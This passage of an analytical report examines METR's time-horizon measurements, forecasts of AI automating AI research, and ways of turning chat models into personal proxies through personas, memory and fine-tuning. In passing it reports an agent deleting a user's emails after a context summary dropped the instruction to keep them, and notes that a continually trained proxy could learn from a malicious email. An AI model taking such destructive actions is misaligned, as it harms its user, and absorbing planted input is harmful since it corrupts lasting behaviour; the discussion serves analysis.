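The intervals widen towards the end because METR was running out of tasks that the newest models couldn't do. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in that range at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra therefore didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

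By June 2026 the problem was worse. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), published that September, relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This evidence is less independent than METR's own measurements, and Anthropic also had the chance to edit the summary.

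In its update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR resumed its measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The working-week horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports come from this update.

That doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than the four months usually given for the earlier chart, but it isn't clear evidence that progress has sped up. With the previous tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure lies between the last two, and the choice of starting date changes the estimate by more than the gap between 110 days and four months. A rough check gives a similar answer. The increase from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 doublings in just under 42 months, or one every 4.4 months.

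Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models were mostly the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November tasks may have had a similar effect.

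### How wrong the horizons could be

Many of the known problems affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. This is why the doubling time held steady in ErnestScribbler's analysis while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. That factor amounts to 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would change the date at which models reach a given threshold by only about four months.

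Other corrections would make the horizons longer. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked on a task for hours and then failed. When ErnestScribbler included failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Another bias could also affect the doubling time. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, who would have finished them faster than the people who did the easy tasks. In that case, the newest models' horizons are too short, and the true growth is faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data, and has asked METR for it.

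Fithian and Nguyen challenge the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log *t* with a flexible function fitted to the data, using the same function for all models. The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, which is why models cross that range so easily.

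This changes the early history most. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes is inside the flat region and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is beyond it, so the 17-fold increase between them overstates how much the models improved. The bent curve also better predicted results that Fithian and Nguyen had held back when fitting it, which is a good reason to prefer it. But from half an hour upwards the curve supports METR's assumption, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their data end with the Mythos preview of spring 2026, before METR added its longest tasks, and another flat stretch might appear among those tasks.

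The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. For recent models, METR estimated in a note on modelling assumptions (2026) that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Part of the problem, according to METR's list of time-horizon limitations (2026), is that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately. If a new model solved more of the longest tasks than Opus 4.5 did, its fitted 50% horizon might rise from 320 to 500 minutes while the slope fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Its calculated 80% horizon would then drop from about 65 minutes to 45, even if the model were no worse at any task.

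The shape of the curve through successive models is uncertain too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four kinds of growth curve to METR's data about equally well, and the four curves differ mainly in their forecasts.

### Work without a checkable answer

METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace a large part of the world's office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026) observed that people often share the chart with that suggestion. METR's original tasks had clear criteria that a program could check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human times are also those of someone new to the project. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take much less time for an experienced colleague, who already knows how the code works and why it is written that way. METR expects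 horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Models can be trained on problems whose answers can be checked, but it is hard to train them in a similar way for work such as choosing a research topic, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models take without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that benchmark and could easily have missed one. It therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

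METR's November update tested judgement directly. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. These are only two tasks, and professional evaluation designers are demanding judges. But METR had seen something similar in June, when Mythos 5 worked on an open-ended research task and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks, which suggests that tasks with checkable answers still require judgement.

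Company records suggest that models can handle much longer tasks in tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Horizons calculated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's current rate. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

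The exact ratio probably doesn't mean much, because one side of the comparison is converted from an index and the other depends on what work employees chose to give the models. Still, METR found an error in the same direction in its own research. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A forecaster who relies on the November figure to predict when every office will have week-long projects done without help is likely to pick too early a date.

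### Best and dependable performance

A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to whether a system can do a small job many times without a mistake. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were writing the test.

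Each of 18 models answered each question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all four variants in a question family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answered one variant correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked at random from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This is 1 for six correct answers and 5/15, or a third, for five. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four variants. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts therefore has a usual score of 96% and a strictest score of only 33% for that family.

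The five best models had ordinary scores of 96% to 98%, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. One weaker model had a strict score of only 18.6%, though it solved nearly every family at least once.

A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

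Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' ordinary scores, and Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to repeat a question or try its variants. The results therefore don't show that people are better at these questions. A model had previously got each question wrong, so the error rates are higher than a user would see in everyday requests. But the test does show that even the strongest models can score 97% and still be noticeably inconsistent.

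### Which measures matter for a proxy

Most tasks Nina would hand to a proxy are short. Declining a dinner invitation takes her about two minutes, so a rise in the 50% horizon from a day to a week makes little difference to how well a proxy could do it. The horizon matters for larger tasks, such as organising a move to another city or disputing a tax bill, where an early mistake can spoil weeks of later work.

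For the short jobs, consistency matters more. A proxy that handles 30 messages a day and gets 99% of them right makes about two mistakes a week. It also matters whether the mistakes are predictable. If the proxy always fails with seating plans, Nina can learn to choose her own seats, but if it fails at random she has to check everything. Of these measures, the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam* comes closest to what she needs to know, although the test uses single questions without tools. With tools, a proxy can sometimes get the information in a picture from a website's code instead, but it can also make mistakes that a single question would never reveal, such as sending the same reply twice.

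METR's judgement tasks are more relevant to the highest delegation level, where the proxy decides what Nina would want. As with choosing a research direction, no program can immediately check whether that decision is right. But a good evaluation of AI has to convince experts in general, while a good decision about the dinner has to suit Nina, and most experts might choose differently.

Both the time horizon and Epoch AI's index leave out knowledge of a particular user by design. METR writes task instructions that contain everything a competent stranger needs. This makes the comparison between people and models fair but means that knowing the user never helps.

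## Projecting the trend to the next generations

The simplest projection assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. After *m* months it is then

*h*(later) = *h*(now) × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in months. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, a year contains 3.3 doublings, so the best models a year later would have a horizon of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. At seven months, which was METR's original estimate, they would reach only about 130 hours.

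An error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, but the gap between the fast and slow projections grows over time. The fast rate would give a horizon three times as long as the slow rate after one year, and more than nine times as long after two (about 4,060 hours compared with 430). Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, models would reach 2,000 hours in May 2028 at the fast rate and in December 2029 at the slow one.

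### Which data to extend

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks a forecaster uses. The table applies METR's estimates to the same 40-hour starting point.

| Models in the trend | Horizon after a year, with METR's 2025 tasks | With METR's tasks of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 130 hours (doubling in 7 months) | 145 hours (196 days) |
| Since 2023 | 185 hours (165 days) | 275 hours (131 days) |
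| Since 2024 | 405 hours (109 days) | 685 hours (89 days) |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, even though they all come from the same organisation. METR points out that its new estimate was inside the old one's confidence interval. This is less reassuring than it looks, because that interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

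There is a decent argument for starting the trend in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that Epoch AI's index also began rising about twice as fast around then, so the change probably wasn't peculiar to METR's tasks. But a short period contains few models, and a few tasks can decide their scores. *How to game the METR plot*, written before METR enlarged its task set, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

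The doubling time might also change as horizons grow. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon reaches 576 hours after one year and about 55,000 hours after two, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the last, the horizon reaches 324 hours after one year and about 1,600 after two. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart after one year, but their projections differ by a factor of more than 30 after two.

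If AI someday does better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, because no task will be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, therefore prefers a curve that bends upwards. This is a reason to expect a bend eventually, but we can't use it to predict when the bend will start.

### What drives the trend

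Computing power is the steadiest driver of the trend. Developers have historically used three to four times as much of it for training runs each year as the year before, and until 2024 time horizons grew at about the same rate. Limits on chip production, electricity or investors' patience could slow the growth in computing power. According to *METR Time Horizons*, sustaining that growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

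Since 2024 horizons have grown about tenfold a year without a matching rise in the growth of computing power. This is probably because developers greatly expanded training on tasks with checkable answers. At first this took little extra computing power. If such training takes 1% of a developer's computing budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

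For this reason *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and Kokotajlo also thought one was more likely than not. METR's November figure shows no sign of it yet. The same driver may also make the chart overstate the models' abilities, since companies train on the kinds of programming and cybersecurity tasks that METR uses, whether or not they care about METR's results.

Better methods let developers get more capability from the same chips. Progress in methods can slow down as good ideas become harder to find and each gain takes more research, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

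The most detailed evidence about AI's help comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The yearly gain rose from about 15 points to 29, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR concluded that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

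Recent forecasts rely heavily on that guess, and outsiders can't check it. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If time horizons sped up as much as the index, a speed-up of 1.9 would cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. METR's November chart shows a doubling time of 3.6 months, although a trend that includes older models would be slow to show a recent change.

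In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task that had an obvious measure of success.

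AI does much worse when it has to find the idea itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover an improvement as good as a recently published training technique that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Because the test used only one technique, this result could be unusually high or low.

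Speeding up researchers' work also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Suppose a project needs five days of programming and five days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days instead of ten, and the developer needs more chips to shorten it much further. Progress that is 1.7 times as fast therefore implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do.

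### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI taking over AI research in 2027. At the time, 2027 was the single most likely year, and the median forecasts were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts four times, and the milestone being forecast has also changed, which makes the dates easy to misread.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
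|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028, from the model | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); early 2032 (Lifland) | Less help expected from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Estimates from programmers' speed and company revenue |
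| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

A superhuman coder could match a programming staff 30 times the size of a company's own, with every programmer as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. The bar for an automated coder is lower. A leading company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher can also do the rest of the research, including choosing what to study.

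AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the longer forecast of December. With the parameters that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland preferred, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. One year came from new estimates of existing parameters, one from slower expected growth in chips and staff, one from counting the computing power that experiments need, and two from a smaller modelled effect of AI on research. The earlier model had left out diminishing returns, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have doubled the rate of progress permanently. It also contained a programming error. The forecast changed mainly because the group had improved its model, and only a little because of events.

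Events mattered more in April. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5, after METR revised its tasks and measured several new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by six months. His median moved by about a year and a half, so a good part of the revision came from his judgement of how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

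In August the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. It is clearer what uplift would count as an automated coder than what time horizon would, but much of the uplift data comes from employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

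The largest shift came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been below 4%. He had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now they all expected one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

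They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) gave July or September 2027. Researchers' self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model in which AI's effect had reached 1.7 by November gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of that data. The February date also comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model. When the authors also required an effect of 1.2 in May, the dates became later. If METR's guess is right, December's correction fixed a real mistake but left the model's estimate of automation's effect too low. The authors haven't settled on an explanation.

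### Erdil and Google DeepMind

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil and Kokotajlo together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

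This disagreement is factual and depends on how quickly research returns diminish as AI supplies more labour while the supply of chips stays the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR's staff saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. But a speed-up that has lasted a year can't establish that the process will continue through many further orders of magnitude, which is what Erdil mostly doubts.

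The gap between 2027 and 2040 is partly due to the forecasts being about different events. The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which has to replace the research staff of an AI company, while the 2040 date is for full automation, which has to reach every other kind of work too. When Patel asked both men how likely AI was to be more competent than any human expert before 2029, their answers were around 20% and over 50%. Both agreed that this isn't a huge difference.

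Google DeepMind's figures seem to directly contradict METR's. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily. AI wrote most of the code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

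Both reports could be correct, since they concern different companies and different indexes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements might be compatible, because AI can do much of the work without raising the rate of progress if research would otherwise have slowed down. Still, the explanation of the gains had changed noticeably in a month.

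In its safety policy, Anthropic tried to define dramatic acceleration in advance, as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in early November that it might meet this threshold very soon. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report.

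### Trend lines, models, scenarios and panels

A trend line is the best method for the next generation or two. It needs few assumptions, anyone can recalculate it, and if it fails, a new model landing far from the line will quickly show it. The AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. By that rule, a forecaster could extend the trend in horizons since 2019 to about 2033, but the faster one since 2024 only to about 2029. The line can't be used to predict a bend before it appears in the data. Extending it far enough can also give absurd results. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031.

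A model with stated parameters is more useful for exploring what would happen if chip supplies tightened or AI took over more research. It also shows which assumption matters most. The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that one of them could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, as in the 10% example above. METR's alternative has eight parameters. A small model is easier to understand, and its failures are easier to diagnose because fewer parameter changes could explain them, but it leaves out things that may turn out to matter.

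Writing a scenario requires explaining how events fit together. *AI 2027* describes spending, security and politics as well as benchmarks, so readers can compare a whole sequence with reality. If the scenario is wrong, they will see a growing delay or an event that never happens. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. But an average pace can hide a large error. Naam calculates that at 80% success the scenario's time horizons were 111 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as Google's. A vivid story also makes its date memorable, and many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction.

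Panels of experts bring in people who don't share one team's assumptions, and the spread of their answers is a useful warning, but many members haven't thought much about forecasting. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be 69 years later. When a small change in wording moves the answer that much, the panel has no settled view. Panels do better on near-term, precisely defined questions, though even there the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were too cautious about time horizons in 2026.

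The trend line deserves the most weight in a forecast of chat models in late 2027, with a range of roughly 130 to 700 hours. The forecast for 2029 depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and a forecaster has to choose a probability for that before extending any trend line.

### Likeness to a person

These projections leave out how much information a system has about a particular person. A model with a 400-hour horizon could plan Nina's move to another city in detail and still have no information about whether she would rather live near her sister or near the sea.

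Progress in AI research may still help. Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible limitations of current models are in learning from little data and learning continually after training. Both abilities matter a lot for a proxy, which has only one person's records and has to keep up as that person changes. He expects such limitations to disappear soon after AI automates AI research. If he is right, a general speed-up in AI research would also make proxies more like their users.

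But automated researchers trying to speed up a program can test it thousands of times a day, while testing how closely a model resembles a person requires new answers from real people. To measure how consistent those people are, researchers have to ask them the same questions again several weeks later, and more computing power doesn't shorten the wait.

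## Turning a chat model into a proxy for one person

Developers can put information about a person in the text the model reads or in the model's weights. The text can include a written persona, notes from memory or the person's original records. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on data from or about the person, either once or continually as the person corrects the system. The table lists the methods from shallowest to deepest.

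| Method | Data | Cost | Typical failure, and how Nina would notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona written from an interview | An hour or two of her time | A page or two of extra text in every request | The model imitates a type of person: it accepts a dinner that most people like her would enjoy |
| Stored memory with retrieval | Ordinary use, plus any apps she connects | Background processing and a few extra paragraphs per request | Notes go out of date: it suggests a steakhouse a year after she became a vegetarian |
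| Long context | Records that fit in the window | The model has to process all of them | An early instruction drops out: it accepts a dinner before a flight |
| Fine-tuning | A large body of her writing | A training run, repeated for each new generation | The style is right but the facts aren't: it declines in her voice and gives a false reason |
| Continual updating | A steady supply of corrections | At least three times the computing of ordinary use | A passing mood becomes a rule: after one exhausting week it declines everything |

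### A persona written from an interview

A persona is a description of a person that a developer gives to a model so that it can imitate or serve that person. To create Nina's persona, a human or AI interviewer asks about her history, habits and opinions. A model then condenses the transcript, and the harness puts the result at the start of every conversation. This works because the model has learned from its training text how different kinds of people tend to write and make choices.

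The interview is much more efficient when the interviewer asks questions whose answers it can't predict. A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information if both answers seem equally likely, but only 0.29 bits if the interviewer is 95% sure of the answer. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen describes a prompt that makes a model think of many questions, write several possible answers to each, and then ask the most interesting one. The model tends to pick questions with unpredictable answers.

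Gwern estimates that the main differences between people in personality and moral values amount to perhaps a few kilobits. If so, a proxy wouldn't need millions of words from its user. But even 1,000 bits would take at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions, or more than eight hours at two a minute. Open-ended answers can each carry more information, if the model interprets them correctly.

Adding detail to a persona can make a model's predictions less accurate. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2025) compared personas that gave only age and gender with detailed customer profiles. As they added detail, the models' internal representations of different personas became more alike. In one version of the Qwen model, the average distance between representations fell from 14.38 to 5.90. Predictions of responses to marketing emails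 were 70% accurate with the simple personas, 59% with automatically written profiles and 51% with profiles written by experts.

These personas combined attributes and didn't describe real people. An interview with Nina would include events and reasons, which may help even when a longer list of attributes doesn't. The results still give a developer good reason to test whether each added paragraph improves predictions.

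### Stored memory and long contexts

With stored memory, the system writes notes about the user and searches them when a new request arrives. The search usually turns the request and each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are most similar to the request's. The harness copies these notes into the context window. An invitation to dinner on Thursday will probably retrieve the note "no dinners before a flight". It may not retrieve a note that Nina has quarrelled with the host's brother, because nothing in the invitation suggests looking for it.

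Notes also go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned being in Singapore. Later, at home in California, the user asked for a takeaway that was still open, and ChatGPT listed places serving food at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. OpenAI's remedy is a background process, also called dreaming, that draws on many past chats and revises the notes. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

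Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's memory improved between the 2025 and 2026 systems. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. The newer system still fell short on more than a quarter of the preference test. A chatbot that makes this kind of mistake may suggest an unsuitable recipe, but a proxy with access to Nina's accounts could make an unsuitable booking.

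A long context reduces the need to decide in advance which facts matter, because the model gets the original records. But space is still limited. If Nina reads and writes 10,000 words a day, GPT-6.2 Astra's window of somewhat over 700,000 words holds about ten weeks of that text. When a long task fills the window, the harness may replace earlier text with a summary, which can leave out something important. Gwern mentions an agent that deleted its user's emails after such a summary dropped the instruction to keep them.

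Gwern also argues that examples in the context mostly help a model find a solution it learned in training, and teach it little new. If so, Nina's records will help less the more she differs from the people in the training data. Gwern reports that a chatbot given 100,000 tokens of Gwern's writing still doesn't write like Gwern. But style is a demanding test, and a model can use a fact stated plainly in its context even if it can't imitate the person who wrote it.

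### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026. Saved memories, a feature introduced in April 2024, are separate notes that the user asked for or that ChatGPT picked out as useful. The newer system continually rewrites a broader summary. ChatGPT looks for context only when this is likely to improve a response, and it may also use that context to word a web search.

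Users can read and correct the summary, but it doesn't show everything ChatGPT can draw on. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again leaves the original source in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. OpenAI may use personal chats and memories to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on, but those models are shared by everyone, so Nina doesn't get a model of her own.

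During a conversation, Claude saves memory as a list of short topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026) explains that Claude now uses the same memory in chat and in Cowork, a product that users give whole tasks to. A user who asks Cowork to draft an update for her manager doesn't have to explain who the manager is or how the update should be written. Each project has a separate memory. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their old chats (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*).

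By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics, though users can allow it to. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. These precautions are sensible, but sensitive facts often explain a person's choices. If Nina declines dinners during Ramadan, a system that can't store her religion may record a month of refusals without the reason for them.

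Gemini can learn from the widest range of behaviour. In January 2026, Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* announced a feature that connects Gemini to paying American subscribers' other Google services. Google lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. To connect Photos, the user has to turn on face grouping and pick out her own face. By August, Google was extending a test version to most countries, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

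In November Google added a summary that sorts what Gemini remembers into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit it and see how it has changed (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). A search history may reveal things that Nina would never think to tell an interviewer. It can also mislead, because a restaurant she searched for may have been for her parents.

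OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe memory as information the system finds and gives to the model. None of their help pages mentions weights trained for a single user. The commercial reasons are fairly clear. One set of weights can serve millions of people, users can correct written notes, and the notes still work after the company replaces the model. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants.

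### Training on the person's writing

Fine-tuning continues next-word training with Nina's emails and messages in place of public text. Each step raises the probability the model assigns to the words she wrote, so it becomes more likely to use her phrasing and, to some extent, to make the choices she would make.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix has 8,192 rows and columns and the small ones are 16 numbers across on their short side, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4% as many. A company could store a separate set of small matrices for each user. Gwern expects LoRA to work about as well as full fine-tuning at first, but to fall behind if a user's data grow to billions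 of tokens.

Nina's choices between drafts can also serve as training data. Xu and colleagues call this response-based modelling, because it represents the user by her preferences among possible answers. These choices can train a reward model for her alone.

A model can learn Nina's style from her writing and still be bad at using the facts in it. If her emails say that her sister owns the Crown bakery, a model fine-tuned on them may be unable to say who owns the Crown bakery. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The same model could usually answer if the emails were in its context window. According to Gwern, training stores each fact in a form that the model can recall only when prompted with similar wording. The proposed remedy is to have a model write paraphrases, questions and comments on what each message means, and to train on those too. But if the model misunderstands one of Nina's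 jokes, its mistaken comment also becomes training data.

Continual updating repeats this training in small steps as the person works. After each new piece of text, the system changes the weights *w* to *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *L* is the error on that text, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. If the proxy drafts "I'd love to come" and Nina changes it to "Sorry, I'm shattered", the update makes her version more likely in similar situations, including ones nobody would have thought to write a note about.

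Working out ∇*L* takes about twice as much computing as reading the text, so the total is at least three times that of ordinary use. Gwern also wants several separately trained models for each user, because disagreement between them would show when the system is unsure. By the same rule, three models would need about nine times as much computing as ordinary use, though Gwern says only "more than six". Smaller models and shorter contexts could offset some of this increase. Gwern's suggested budget in mid-2026 was over $1,000 per user per month.

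New training can also damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers this largely solved for large models if developers mix in a little old data, which might add only 5% to the cost. Kokotajlo counts continual learning among the most plausible remaining weaknesses of current models. Both could be right, since a model can keep its old skills and still learn the wrong lesson from a correction. The correction "Sorry, I'm shattered", for example, might be about that Thursday, about the friend or about dinners in general. A system that trains on everything it reads could also learn from a stranger's malicious email, and the damage would last after the conversation ended.

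### Chat training and imitation

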